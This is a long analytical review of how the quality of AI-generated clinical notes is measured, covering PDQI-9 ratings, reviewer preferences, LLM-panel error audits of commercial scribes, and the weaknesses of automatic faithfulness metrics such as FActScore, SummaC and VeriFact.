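Brunner, Morrissey and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Scribe Technology in Simulated Patient Encounters Across Specialties*, tested two scribes in February 2025 with 16 specialists in cardiology, gastroenterology, neurology, and hematology and oncology. The specialists saw actors playing patients, sometimes with an interpreter or a noisy interruption, and rated the resulting notes. The notes averaged 36.2 out of 50. Among the individual items, "succinct" had the highest average, at 3.9, and "thorough" the lowest, at 3.4.

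One would expect roughly this from notes that are short because they leave things out, and some of the specialists' comments support that reading. One cardiologist had asked about the patient's illicit drug use, but the note did not mention it, so a later reader might assume that nobody had asked. An oncology note had the opposite problem, listing allergies as "none" when nobody had asked about them.

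The scores themselves are weaker evidence of emptiness. The averages for "organized" and "comprehensible" were both 3.5, so the specialists did not rate the notes' readability much higher than their coverage of the visit. *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation* is closer to the fluent but empty pattern, with 4.6 for comprehensibility and 3.9 for thoroughness. But thoroughness was also the lowest-rated item for the physicians' notes in Palm's study and for the clinicians' notes on the filmed Veterans Affairs visits. Brunner's study had no human notes for comparison.

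Readers also can't tell from a low thoroughness score why information is missing. Cardiologists gave the notes 2.8 for thoroughness and neurologists gave them 3.8. The cardiologists wanted earlier scans and blood tests in their notes, but neither scribe had access to the patient's record. Leaving out those results counts as an omission here only if someone mentioned them during the visit. A scribe company would need to connect its product to the record to include results nobody mentioned, and improve what its model selects from the conversation to reduce omissions.

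A high score for succinctness also doesn't mean that the scribe left out the right things. The invented blood pressure note that omitted the patient's fainting was very succinct. Products also balance succinctness and thoroughness differently. In Foo's study, the scribe that scored highest for thoroughness did poorly on succinctness, while another did well on succinctness but was less thorough.

An average score doesn't show how serious each omission was. An average thoroughness score of 3.4 could mean that most notes missed a minor detail or that a few missed the reason for the visit. In a commentary on Reddy's study, Tierney and Lee called for future evaluations to define how much each aspect of quality matters. That would help evaluators interpret the total score, but they would still need to know which facts the notes left out.

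### Is a preferred note a better note?

Researchers sometimes skip the PDQI-9 items and ask which of two notes a reviewer prefers. O'Kane and colleagues mention in their summary of the evidence on note quality that reviewers often prefer AI notes. In Palm's study, raters preferred the AI note in 47% of comparisons and the physician's note in 39%, and had no preference in the rest.

That lead, 89 choices to 74, is weak evidence that raters preferred the AI notes. If they had no preference, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about a quarter of the time, even if all their choices were independent. The result also depended heavily on the human writer. In obstetrics and gynecology, raters chose the physician's note 26 times and the AI note 6 times. In the other four specialties combined, they chose the AI note 83 times and the physician's 48 times.

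Raters preferred the AI notes more often, despite their lower accuracy and more frequent hallucinations. This could be reasonable if most of the invented details were trivial and easy to delete. Or the raters may have liked the longer, better organized notes without checking every claim. Palm and colleagues do not report whether raters still preferred an AI note after finding a hallucination in it, which would have helped distinguish these explanations.

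Preferences also depend on what the reviewer thinks the text is for. In *Large language model–based simplification of breast imaging reports*, physicians preferred the radiologist's report to the AI's simplified version in 74% of evaluations, but judged the AI version better suited to patients in 81%. *Consumer Attitudes Towards AI in Digital Health* (2026) reports an Australian survey in which 195 of 275 people would rather receive an AI summary of a consultation than a clinician's. Some who preferred the clinician's summary said it had more details. The survey used only one pair of summaries, so it can't show which kind is usually more complete.

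Some evidence suggests that preferences reflect content. *From Feedback to Checklists* (2025) describes a checklist for AI notes, built from feedback from users of a commercial scribe. In 109 pairs of assessments and plans, the preferred versions scored significantly higher on the checklist. However, an LLM wrote and applied the checklist, and a list based on users' complaints can only cover problems that users noticed.

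A preference is also relative, so a reviewer may strongly prefer one of two drafts even if both omit the fainting. An evaluator could learn more from the comparison by having reviewers list the critical facts from the recording before they see either draft, then checking whether the draft they prefer contains more of those facts.

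## An error count of three AI scribes on 142 consultations

In *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025) graded notes from five AI scribes against lists of key facts from 14 simulated visits. The worst scribe omitted or misreported 46% of the facts, but its notes averaged 32.3 out of 45 on the PDQI-9, close to the 35.0 averaged by the scribe with the fewest errors. In *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, all six scribes left something out at least once, but evaluators rated every scribe's notes good or excellent.

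An error count can reveal problems that a rating hides, but the count depends on what the reviewer accepts as an error. Fox and colleagues found at least one confirmed failure in 31.3% of notes from three commercial scribes. When they gave one of their AI reviewers a less skeptical instruction and changed nothing else, it found failures in 96.5% of a sample of those notes.

### From 13,678 suspected errors to 618

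Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations through the three products. Of these, 57 were recordings of UK primary care consultations with actors as patients, 45 were simulated US clinic visits, and 40 were scenarios that the researchers wrote, most with details that scribes tend to mishandle. Scribes B and C listened to audio. Scribe A received transcripts and wrote two notes per consultation, one detailed and one short. This produced 565 notes, all from June or August 2026, so the products are much newer than those in Palm's and Reddy's studies. None of the scribes had access to a patient record.

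Claude Opus 5, an LLM from Anthropic, then read every note twelve times alongside its transcript. In each of eleven passes, it looked for one kind of error, such as a wrong dose or a missing fact, and in the twelfth it looked for any other errors. It flagged 13,678 suspected errors in total. It rated 5,898 of them as high or medium importance, and the rest were dropped.

Two models, Claude Opus 5 again and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, reviewed each of the 5,898 suspected errors. They were told to reject a suspected error if they could defend doing so or if they were unsure. They could reject it because, for example, the note only paraphrased the transcript, the note made a justified clinical inference, or the error had no clinical importance. A third model decided when the two disagreed. Both reviewers upheld 423 suspected errors and the third model upheld another 195, for a total of 618.

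These 618 findings include duplicates, because several passes could report the same mistake. In one consultation, a doctor proposed a thumb splint, immediately withdrew it and chose a wrist brace instead. Two scribes recorded the splint as if the patient had received it, which produced 11 findings from about two errors. Fox and colleagues estimate that the 618 findings represent about 265 distinct errors. To avoid double counting, their headline rate is the share of notes with at least one finding, which was 177 of 565, or 31.3% (confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%).

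That rate depends on the mix of consultations. It was 43.4% for the UK recordings but 13.5% for ten scenarios whose author did not know about the planned traps. Without the researchers' own scenarios, it would have been about 37%. The procedure probably also missed some errors, since nobody checked the 7,780 suspected errors that the importance filter removed. The study had no clinician-written notes for comparison, so it can't show whether scribes make more errors than doctors.

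The researchers did the study at Composo and build evaluation tools commercially, so they have an interest in showing that evaluation matters. They published their prompts and findings but did not name the products or release the scribes' notes.

### Errors that make a note look complete

Fox and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to group similar findings. These were the six largest groups:

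| Failure | Findings | Consultations | Scribes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing allergies and medications | 111 | 33 | A, B, C |
| Invented name or sex | 93 | 34 | A, B, C |
| Diagnosis missing although the clinician stated it | 53 | 22 | A |
| Relative timing turned into a calendar date | 44 | 17 | B, C |
| Examination recorded for a remote consultation | 42 | 10 | B, C |
| Planned test recorded as done | 32 | 11 | A, B, C |

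The missing diagnoses come closest to a fluent but empty note, because everything left in the note can be true. One example is the gastroenteritis note, which kept the doctor's advice but dropped the reason for it. All 53 findings came from Scribe A, in both of its formats, so the cause is more likely how that product structures its notes than something all LLMs do, and its maker could probably fix it. Other products can have a similar problem, though. Anderson and colleagues report several cases in which scribes failed to combine the history and examination into an assessment, even though the clinician had said the suspected diagnosis and the reasoning aloud.

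Recorded examinations that never took place are harder to spot. In one telephone consultation, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient but could not. Scribe C's note still had a physical examination section describing the rash. The description may have been accurate, since a patient can describe a rash over the phone, but a later reader would think a clinician had seen it. Templates that insert a normal examination by default create the same kind of false record. Fox and colleagues had no reliable label for which consultations were remote, so no rate can be calculated from the ten affected consultations.

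The planned tests recorded as done include the heart tracing that a clinician still had to arrange. In a smaller group of 14 findings, the notes recorded options as decisions. One clinician offered a choice between two antibiotics, and the note listed both as prescribed.

A scribe can also make a firm decision sound tentative. Anderson and colleagues rated only one error as carrying a risk of death. The patient had pneumonia and sepsis, and the clinician planned to admit them immediately and give a specific dose of an antibiotic. The scribe wrote that the doctors were considering admission and would start antibiotics only if tests confirmed an infection. It did not name the drug. The error is easy to miss because the note still reads like a sensible plan.

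The scribes sometimes made up facts that were inaudible on the recording. One patient's name was inaudible, and Scribe C called them "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. In another consultation, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, and Scribe B's note stated that they were allergic to aspirin. Leaving the allergy field blank would have been safer, because the patient had chest pain and a doctor who believed the note might withhold aspirin during a heart attack.

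A scribe with access to the patient's record would usually have the name and sex already. A scribe in daily use also has the date of the visit, so it can legitimately turn "yesterday" into a date. Invented identities and dates make up 22% of all findings, but only 37 of the 177 notes with a finding had no other kind. Excluding them lowers the share of notes with a finding from 31.3% to 24.8%.

The lower figure isn't a forecast for scribes with access to records, because a record might also prevent other errors, such as wrong medication lists, or could introduce outdated text. Removing the two groups also reverses the order of Scribes B and C, so small differences between products in a study like this are a weak basis for choosing which one to buy.

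### What changing one instruction did

To measure the effect of the reviewers' skepticism, Fox and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 review 115 of the notes again, which contained 1,295 suspected errors. They gave it the same notes and transcripts, but this time told it to uphold a suspected error if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable.

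| Reviewer | Instruction | Suspected errors upheld | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Skeptical | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Skeptical | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third model for ties | Skeptical | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Less skeptical | 79.0% | 96.5% |

With the new instruction, Claude Opus 5 upheld every suspected error that the full panel had upheld, plus 889 more. The two instructions therefore seem to set different thresholds for the same kind of judgment. The share upheld changed most for text under the wrong heading. The panel upheld 4.3% of these suspected errors, presumably because a skeptic can argue that the information is in the note somewhere. The less skeptical review upheld 88.5%, since most people would want to move the text.

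The choice of model also affected the count. If Fox and colleagues had used only GPT-5.5, they would have found failures in more than half of the sampled notes, instead of the third reported in "One note in three". Using a panel made little difference, because it flagged the same share of notes as Claude Opus 5 did alone. They ran the panel only once, so nobody knows how much the count would change on a second run.

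Neither 27.8% nor 96.5% is the true error rate. A hospital worried about patient safety might prefer the 27.8% figure because it excludes most trivial complaints. The 96.5% figure may be a better guide to how much editing the notes need, although it is probably still too high, because doctors don't read each draft twelve times looking for errors.

*Beyond Literal Summarization* (Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect for hallucinations in notes on 100 consultations. When an LLM judge counted anything not explicitly stated in the transcript as a hallucination, the average hallucination rate was 35.2%. The rate fell to 9.1% when the judge also accepted reasonable medical inferences and could consult a database of medical terms. Human annotators found a rate of 10.4%, but similar averages don't prove that they and the judge flagged the same statements.

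The looser rule makes sense when a patient says a drug's brand name and the note gives its generic name. But it also accepts "in no acute distress" if the patient's vital signs are normal, even if nobody said how the patient looked. A note could contain several such phrases, get a perfect score and give the next doctor very little information. Vachhani and colleagues did the research for Augnito, a clinical documentation vendor, which benefits from a standard that produces lower hallucination rates.

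### Two doctors who almost always agreed

AI models did all the searching and reviewing in the three-scribe study, so Fox and colleagues had doctors check samples of the results. One author, a physician, upheld 20 of 21 findings, and a clinician with no other role in the study upheld 12 of 12. Neither knew which suspected errors the panel had upheld.

This is less reassuring than it looks, because the doctors judged 45 of the 46 suspected errors in the samples to be genuine, including all 13 that the panel had rejected. Someone who simply agreed that every item was an error would have given almost the same answers. The samples included no deliberately false errors to test whether the doctors would reject them.

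The 13 items came from a pool of 1,697 that the panel had rated as highly important but rejected. If even half of that pool is genuine, counting those items would more than double the number of findings.

In a separate check, the physician author looked at ten omissions that the panel had rejected. This time, the physician called eight of them fair rejections and could not decide on the other two. One explanation is that the physician was asked whether each was a real omission that the study should have counted. A doctor might want to fill a gap before signing a note without thinking it belongs in an error count. The items were also of a different kind, and the physician saw only part of the note for most of them. Still, a doctor's verdict may depend on the wording of the question, as the AI model's did.

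### Why other audits found more omissions

Omissions made up only 23.1% of the findings in the three-scribe study, but they were the majority of errors in several other audits. In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025), residents read scripts of 11 real visits aloud to two scribes, then looked for errors in the drafts. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* (Draper, Cox and colleagues, 2025) compared notes from seven scribes with transcripts of eight acted consultations. Anderson and colleagues used the same 14 visits and lists of key facts that Kernberg and colleagues had used to test ChatGPT-4, so the results of those two studies are not fully independent.

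| Audit | What it tested | Omissions as a share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Kernberg and colleagues | ChatGPT-4 | 86.3% |
| Draper and colleagues | Seven scribes | 83.8% |
| Biro and colleagues | Two scribes | 83% and 54% |
| Anderson and colleagues | Five scribes | 76.3% |
| Fox and colleagues | Three scribes | 23.1% |

The method, rather than any improvement in newer scribes, could explain much of the gap in omissions. Fox's panel upheld 24.6% of suspected fabrications and only 6.1% of suspected omissions. A reviewer can confirm a fabrication by checking that the fact isn't in the transcript. To confirm an omission, the reviewer must also decide that the missing fact belonged in the note, and the panel was told to reject anything uncertain. If the panel had upheld omissions at the same rate as fabrications, omissions would have been its largest category. AI judges in general are worse at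 noticing missing facts than added ones, according to the companion paper *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026).

A list of key facts has the opposite effect. Experts have already decided what belongs in the note, so every missing item counts as an omission. An invented fact isn't on the list, so the grader has to notice it separately.

Fox and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 classify 40 of the omissions the panel had rejected. It classed 26 as unimportant or not required in that kind of note and three as mistakes by the panel. In ten cases, the supposedly missing fact was elsewhere in the note. The panel would treat a penicillin allergy as recorded, for example, if it appeared in the patient's history but not in the allergy list. A doctor who checked only the list before prescribing would miss it.

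The share of errors that are omissions also differs between products. Biro's reviewers applied the same standard to both scribes, and omissions made up 55 of one scribe's 66 errors and 33 of the other's 61. Product design may also determine how much a note can include. Draper and colleagues found that each scribe wrote summaries of similar length for every consultation, even though one consultation lasted about 5 minutes and another about 11. But longer summaries did not have significantly fewer errors, so asking a vendor for longer notes may not help.

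Omissions are typically less serious than hallucinations, but they are so common that they can still do more harm in total. The doctors in Draper's study rated 18.8% of hallucinations at least 4 out of 5 for severity, compared with 5.3% of omissions, but omissions made up 60% of all errors rated 4 or higher.

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, the source of the sentence-level rates that O'Kane and colleagues cite. They counted 84 hallucinated sentences and 286 omitted sentences that could have changed a patient's diagnosis or treatment. One missing fact can span several sentences of conversation, so the true difference in the number of errors may be smaller. But an auditor who looked only for hallucinations would have missed most of the serious errors.

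### Errors per note and per sentence

The audits also use different denominators. The last column of this table recalculates each rate from the same data:

| Audit | Published rate | Another way to count |
|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | 2.9 errors per note | An error in 70% of notes |
| Fox and colleagues | A finding in 31.3% of notes | About 0.5 distinct errors per note |
| Asgari and colleagues, hallucinations | 1.47% of note sentences | 0.42 sentences per note |
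| Asgari and colleagues, omissions | 3.45% of transcript sentences | 3.8 sentences per note |

A rate per sentence looks small because a note has many sentences. The notes in Asgari's study had an average of 29. If hallucinations occurred at random, the share of notes with at least one would be:

Share of notes affected = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

Here r is the share of sentences that are hallucinations and n is the number of sentences in a note. With r = 0.0147 and n = 29, the formula gives 35% of notes with at least one hallucination. Hallucinations probably cluster in certain notes, which would make the true share lower. It can't be higher than 42%, because there were only 191 hallucinated sentences in 450 notes. A vendor could therefore accurately advertise a hallucination rate of 1.5% even though up to four notes in ten might contain a hallucination.

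Both numbers come from 18 experiments that mainly compared prompts and workflows for GPT-4, not from a finished product. Asgari and colleagues, most of whom worked at the scribe vendor Tortus AI, ran each one on 25 consultations. One experiment, in which the model extracted a list of facts from the transcript before writing the note, produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations. Another produced three hallucinations, 54 minor omissions and no major ones. The overall rate therefore depends partly on how many poorly performing prompts and workflows the researchers tested.

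Taylor found at least one omission in 18% of drafts, close to the 15.4% of notes in Fox and colleagues' study. The similarity may be a coincidence, because the two studies identified omissions differently. Taylor's physicians worked from memory, typically about four hours after the visit, and reported missing information that they would have included themselves. Fox's panel had the transcript but rejected most suspected omissions. Both methods probably undercount omissions.

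As with the filmed Veterans Affairs visits, the share of notes with an error does not show how much is missing from each note. Anderson's measure captures this by counting the share of key facts that a note omits or misreports. It averaged 26.3% across the five scribes and is close to the opposite of coverage. However, experts must list the key facts for every visit, which is practical for 14 simulated visits but not for thousands of real ones.

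A hospital choosing between two scribes can avoid many of these problems by running the same consultations through both and counting errors with the same instructions and unit. The AI models in Fox's procedure cost about $530 for 565 notes. A sample of 115 notes was too small to distinguish two products whose true rates differ by ten percentage points, because its confidence interval ran from 20.5% to 36.6%.

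## Faithfulness scores for summaries that say little

An error count depends on a person or a panel of LLMs deciding what counts as an error. Faithfulness metrics are an automatic alternative. They check whether the source supports what a summary contains and usually report a score between 0 and 1. They can catch hallucinations, but most start from the summary, so they miss omissions.

Some metrics even give higher scores to summaries that say less. In one experiment, adding the phrase "the document discusses" raised scores about as much as correcting a factual error did. In another, models trained to state the obvious scored more than 80% on factual precision.

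### How the metrics check a summary

Some metrics rely on entailment. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. For example, "he takes metformin for diabetes" entails "he has diabetes". SummaC uses a model trained to recognize entailment to compare the summary's sentences with the source's, then combines the results into one score.

Other metrics use question answering. To test faithfulness, QuestEval generates questions from the summary, such as "What does the patient take for diabetes?" It then answers them from the source and checks whether the answers match.

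AlignScore and MiniCheck are language models trained to score how well a source supports a claim. AlignScore was trained on several related tasks, and MiniCheck on artificial examples. A general LLM can also give such a score when prompted, without this training.

FActScore uses an LLM to split a text into small claims and check each one against a reference such as Wikipedia. The score is the text's factual precision, meaning the share of its claims that the reference supports.

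Many of these models can't read a whole hospital chart at once. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, handle long sources by searching for the K passages most similar to each summary sentence. They then calculate:

Sentence score = highest of M(s, d₁), M(s, d₂), …, M(s, d_K)

Summary score = sum of sentence scores ÷ number of sentences in the summary

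Here s is a sentence in the summary, the d's are the passages, and M is whichever metric the evaluator chooses. A passage affects the score only if it resembles something in the summary. If a patient mentions fainting and no summary sentence is about anything similar, the search will probably not retrieve that part of the conversation.

Padding can also raise the average. Suppose a summary has four sentences with an average score of 0.60. Adding a fifth that scores 0.95 raises the summary's score to 0.67 without correcting any errors.

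Question-answering metrics can detect omissions if they take their questions from the source instead of the summary. Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2020) tested a metric of each kind in *GO FIGURE*, and the one with questions from the source gave more robust results across different kinds of text. If a summary leaves out fainting, a question about fainting would expose the omission, but the metric might generate a question about parking instead.

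Gabriel and colleagues also suggested that an empty summary should score about 0. Factual precision is undefined for an empty summary, because it would be zero claims divided by zero. A sentence with no facts is nearly as empty, so ideally it would also score close to 0.

### Adding "the document discusses"

In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024), Ramprasad and Wallace looked for phrases that would raise scores without adding any facts. They searched the summaries that each metric had scored highest for unusually common word pairs, which gave them the fragment "the document discusses". They also wrote a sentence asserting that the summary agrees with the document. They scored each alone and then added them to real summaries.

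On their own, the phrases scored over 0.2 points higher on average than the real summaries on SummaC, AlignScore, MiniCheck and UniEval, another trained scorer. Adding them to the summaries raised scores by 0.1 to 0.15. Ramprasad and Wallace also give some examples, which they picked to show large effects:

| Metric | Original summary | Phrase alone | Summary plus phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
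| UniEval | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| AlignScore | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| MiniCheck | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.49 |

For UniEval and MiniCheck, the last figure is almost exactly halfway between the other two, as averaging would produce. SummaC and AlignScore scored the padded summaries above that average, so the phrase may also have made the original sentence look better supported.

The score increases were often larger than those from replacing a small, older summarizer with a model such as GPT-4. A hospital using one of these metrics to choose between two summarizers could therefore pick the one with more filler.

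One objection is that no real summarizer would write only "the document discusses", so the metrics' developers had no reason to prepare for it. Ramprasad and Wallace reply that developers present these metrics as suitable for any pair of source and summary. The objection also seems weaker for clinical notes, where phrases like "medication discussed" are common. But the experiment didn't test such phrases, and they might raise scores less than "the document discusses" does.

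The phrases had little effect on the scores from two of the six metrics, QuestEval and a prompted LLM, GPT-4o mini. QuestEval's scores also showed no meaningful improvement when people corrected factual errors, so its stability is little reason to recommend it. GPT-4o mini's scores did respond to corrections.

The LLM sometimes relied on its own knowledge instead of the source. Ramprasad and Wallace tested this with Wikipedia articles and altered versions that contradicted them. The LLM scored an unsupported claim above a supported one in 0.2% of cases with the original articles and 3.1% with the altered ones, where the unsupported claim was true in the real world.

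That is still rare, and newer LLMs may do better. But patients' records contain many facts that look wrong by textbook standards. If a specialist has deliberately prescribed an unusually high dose, an LLM might mark down a note that records it correctly.

### Stating the obvious

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed in *CORE* that FActScore has a similar weakness. They trained two language models to write biographies in two useless styles. In the uninformative style, a footballer "can move" and "has certain abilities". In the repetitive style, the biography says in about twenty different ways that he plays football.

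Ordinary biographies by one of the models, Mistral 7B, had a factual precision of 54.0%. After training, its uninformative biographies scored 83.0% and its repetitive ones 78.0%. The other model, GPT-2, is from 2019 and has very little information about most people, but its uninformative biographies scored 82.2%. Its repetitive ones scored 35.4%, probably because repetition raises the score only if the model can produce at least one true fact to repeat.

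Filler can also hide errors. Jiang and colleagues took ordinary biographies, gave each true claim a 50% chance of being changed into a false one, and then added useless sentences. With fewer than ten of these sentences added, the corrupted biographies scored higher than the originals.

Some metrics try to prevent this by requiring a minimum number of facts. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines precision with a measure called Recall@K, which in its usual form is:

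Recall@K = supported claims ÷ K, up to a maximum of 1

Here K is the number of facts the evaluator expects, so a very short answer scores lower. But any supported claim counts toward K. If K is 8, the invented note from earlier, with its ten true but mostly trivial statements, gets perfect precision and recall even though it omits the patient's chest tightness.

### How Core chooses which claims to count

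Jiang and colleagues' remedy, Core, goes between splitting a text into claims and checking them. It works as follows:

1. An LLM splits the text into claims, as in FActScore.
2. An entailment model compares every pair of claims. If one entails the other, Core can select only one of them. This removes most repetition.
3. The evaluator writes a list, H, of statements that would be true of any subject. For biographies, H had nine statements, such as "X is a person" and "X breathes".
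4. Core gives each claim a weight according to how surprising it is to someone who already knows H.
5. Core selects the permitted set of claims with the highest total weight.
6. The original metric checks only the selected claims.

The weight of a claim c is:

w(c) = −log P(c | H)

P(c | H) is the probability that the claim is true, given the statements in H. A near-certain claim has a weight close to 0. Core subtracts a small constant from every weight, so the most obvious claims get negative weights and selecting them would lower the total. Core also limits the number of selected claims that do not follow from the original text, because LLMs sometimes garble a sentence when they split it into claims.

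This example again uses the invented man whose blood pressure note omitted his fainting. Suppose he takes 5 mg of ramipril, a blood pressure drug, and a new version of the note gives the dose as 10 mg and still omits the fainting. H contains two statements: the patient attended, and he and the doctor talked about his health. The calculation uses invented probabilities, natural logarithms and a constant of 0.1.

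| Claim in the note | P(c given H) | Weight | Weight minus 0.1 | Selected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He attended today | 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.09 | No |
| He and the doctor talked about his health | 0.97 | 0.03 | −0.07 | No |
| He takes medication | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.26 | No |
| He takes ramipril | 0.05 | 3.00 | 2.90 | No |
| He takes 10 mg of ramipril | 0.02 | 3.91 | 3.81 | Yes |
| His blood pressure is 128/76 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 4.51 | Yes |

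The three claims about medication entail one another in a chain, so Core can keep only one, and it keeps the most specific. Five of the six claims are true, which gives an ordinary precision of 83%. Core checks only two claims, so the wrong dose lowers its score to 50%.

If the note had given the right dose, it would have scored 100% with or without Core. Core can only select from claims in the note, and the note doesn't mention the fainting.

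### What Core did to the scores

Jiang and colleagues tested Core on several subjects. For answers to medical questions, they used SAFE, a metric similar to FActScore that checks claims against web search results.

| Text | Without Core | With Core |
|---|---|---|
| **Biographies (FActScore)** | | |
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, uninformative | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% |
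| GPT-2, uninformative | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| **Medical answers (SAFE)** | | |
| Mistral, ordinary | 83.4% | 71.3% |
| Mistral, uninformative | 83.6% | 4.2% |
| Mistral, repetitive | 87.3% | 1.8% |

With Core, the ordinary text again scored highest in both subjects. Core worked less well on Mistral's uninformative biographies, which still scored 36.2%. Perhaps some of their vague claims did not follow clearly enough from the nine statements in H.

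The ordinary medical answers also lost 12 points, which is to be expected if Core was mainly removing claims that were true but obvious. But Jiang and colleagues did not have people judge which claims were worth keeping, so Core may have removed some useful ones too. The models were also trained to produce extreme examples, while a real clinical note usually mixes filler with facts.

### Surprising is not the same as important

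Surprise is a poor measure of clinical importance. The name of a patient's dog might have a probability of 0.001 and a weight of 6.9, while "no known drug allergies" might have a probability of 0.8 and a weight of 0.2. But the allergy statement matters far more to a doctor about to prescribe penicillin.

Core uses the weights only to select claims, and every selected claim counts equally in the final score. A claim about the dog's name therefore can't count for more than one about the allergies, but a note full of specific trivia could still get a perfect score.

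Routine negative findings are a bigger problem because Core may drop them altogether. An evaluator filtering out boilerplate might reasonably put "no known drug allergies" in H. Core would then skip that sentence even when nobody had asked about allergies, as in Brunner and colleagues' oncology note.

Jiang and colleagues allow other weights, and sometimes combine surprise with a judgment of whether a claim is relevant. A hospital could give allergies, drugs and diagnoses high weights even when they are predictable, but it would then be estimating salience, which is harder to estimate than surprise.

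### What newer tests found

Those experiments used older models, but tests from 2025 and 2026 show that the basic problem remains. The clearest results come from *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026), in which recent LLMs explained Formula 1 strategy decisions using timing data. The data contain every pit stop and tire change, so Santillana could list all the relevant facts for each decision and measure coverage as well as precision.

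| Model and language | Precision | Coverage | Combined (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, English | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, English | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Grok 4.3, English | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Grok 4.3, Portuguese | 0.89 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek had the same precision in English, but DeepSeek covered nearly twice as many of the facts. Grok's precision was almost identical in English and Portuguese, but its coverage in Portuguese was little more than half as high. Someone who looked only at precision would have missed both differences. The English comparison is imperfect because a content filter blocked 71 of the prompts for DeepSeek and Grok.

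Santillana emphasizes that the most precise model ranked last once coverage counted, but this was true only in Portuguese. In English, the most precise model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, came second on the combined score. You can therefore infer very little about a model's coverage from its high precision.

When five of the models were asked to state every fact they could support, their average coverage fell from 0.60 to 0.47, and only two improved. The result might differ for clinical notes, but a hospital probably shouldn't assume that adding "be complete" to an AI scribe's prompt will make its notes more complete.

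Not all current metrics reward vague text. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) describes a test of RAGAS, which uses an LLM to check an answer's claims against the text supplied with the question. RAGAS counted "I don't have that information" as an unsupported claim. None of the 20 answers in the test got a perfect score, even though the researcher considered five of them free of unsupported claims.

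A metric this strict might well penalize "the document discusses". But it could also penalize a scribe for writing "allergies not discussed", which is useful because the next doctor then knows to ask about them. A scribe developer who wanted a higher score could delete the sentence, and the next doctor would no longer see from the note that allergies hadn't been discussed.

Matching details can also distort faithfulness scores. *Provenance Before Prose* (2026) reports that FActScore gave a perfect 1.00 to a summary that reversed a drug study's result, because the summary reused the right numbers. The metric gave 0.00 to another summary that correctly reported a rise from 2.77 to 5.76, because the source worded the change differently.

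Mujahid and colleagues tested six metrics on summaries of stories, court judgments and scientific papers by rewriting the summaries without changing their meaning. All six metrics' scores changed to some extent. On the court judgments, AlignScore gave much lower scores to summaries that had become shorter but remained accurate. Such scoring may discourage good summaries of long records.

The metrics were also less reliable for sentences that draw on many parts of a source. A hospital summary might include a sentence like "her kidneys recovered as the infection cleared", which a reader may find more useful than a single blood test result. A summarizer tuned to score well on such metrics might learn to avoid sentences like this.

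### VeriFact and the case for checking claims

The best argument for faithfulness checks is that they can find plausible errors in a summary when the record is too long for anyone to reread. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this for summaries of hospital stays. The system splits both the summary and the patient's record into sentences or smaller claims. For each claim in the summary, it retrieves up to 50 related facts from the record. An LLM then labels the claim as supported, not supported or not addressed and explains why.

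In one example, an LLM wrote in a summary that a 77-year-old man with a bile duct infection needed a breathing tube because his shock was worsening. VeriFact found nursing notes that recorded the tube was for a procedure. The false explanation makes medical sense, so a doctor who hadn't treated him would have had no reason to doubt it.

Chung and colleagues tested the system on summaries for 100 intensive care patients. Each patient had one summary by a clinician and one by an LLM. Twenty-five clinicians spent 1,618 hours labeling the claims, with three clinicians for each claim, and the researchers used the majority label as the correct answer. These are the results for the LLM's summaries:

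| Unit | Two clinicians agreed | VeriFact agreed with the majority label |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sentences | 84.7% | 92.7% |
| Single claims | 88.5% | 88.8% |

The system later appeared in *NEJM AI*, and HLTH's *Stanford's VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026) reports 93.2% agreement between the system and clinicians. The final version of the data, *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026), includes results from several newer LLMs, which may explain the small increase.

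HLTH compares VeriFact's 93.2% with the 88.5% agreement between clinicians and reports that the researchers took this as evidence that AI can check facts more consistently than manual review. VeriFact's result is impressive, but the comparison favors it because matching a majority is easier than matching one other person. If two clinicians each matched the correct label 94% of the time and made independent mistakes, they would agree with each other only about 89% of the time. By this rough estimate, an average clinician would do better than the original VeriFact on single claims and about as well on sentences.

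Agreement was also high partly because the record supported most of the claims in the LLM's summaries. Unsupported claims were much harder to judge, even for people. When at least one of the three clinicians labeled a claim as not supported, their average agreement fell to 34%, about what you would expect if they had split two to one nearly every time. So overall agreement above 90% doesn't show that VeriFact finds 90% of the errors.

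VeriFact did worse on the summaries written by clinicians, who knew things not in the available record. Even when the researchers merged the two negative labels, agreement was only about 79%. Chung and colleagues expect that performance would also fall if a clinician added their own information to an AI draft. Such additions may be the most valuable part of the note, but VeriFact would flag them for having no source.

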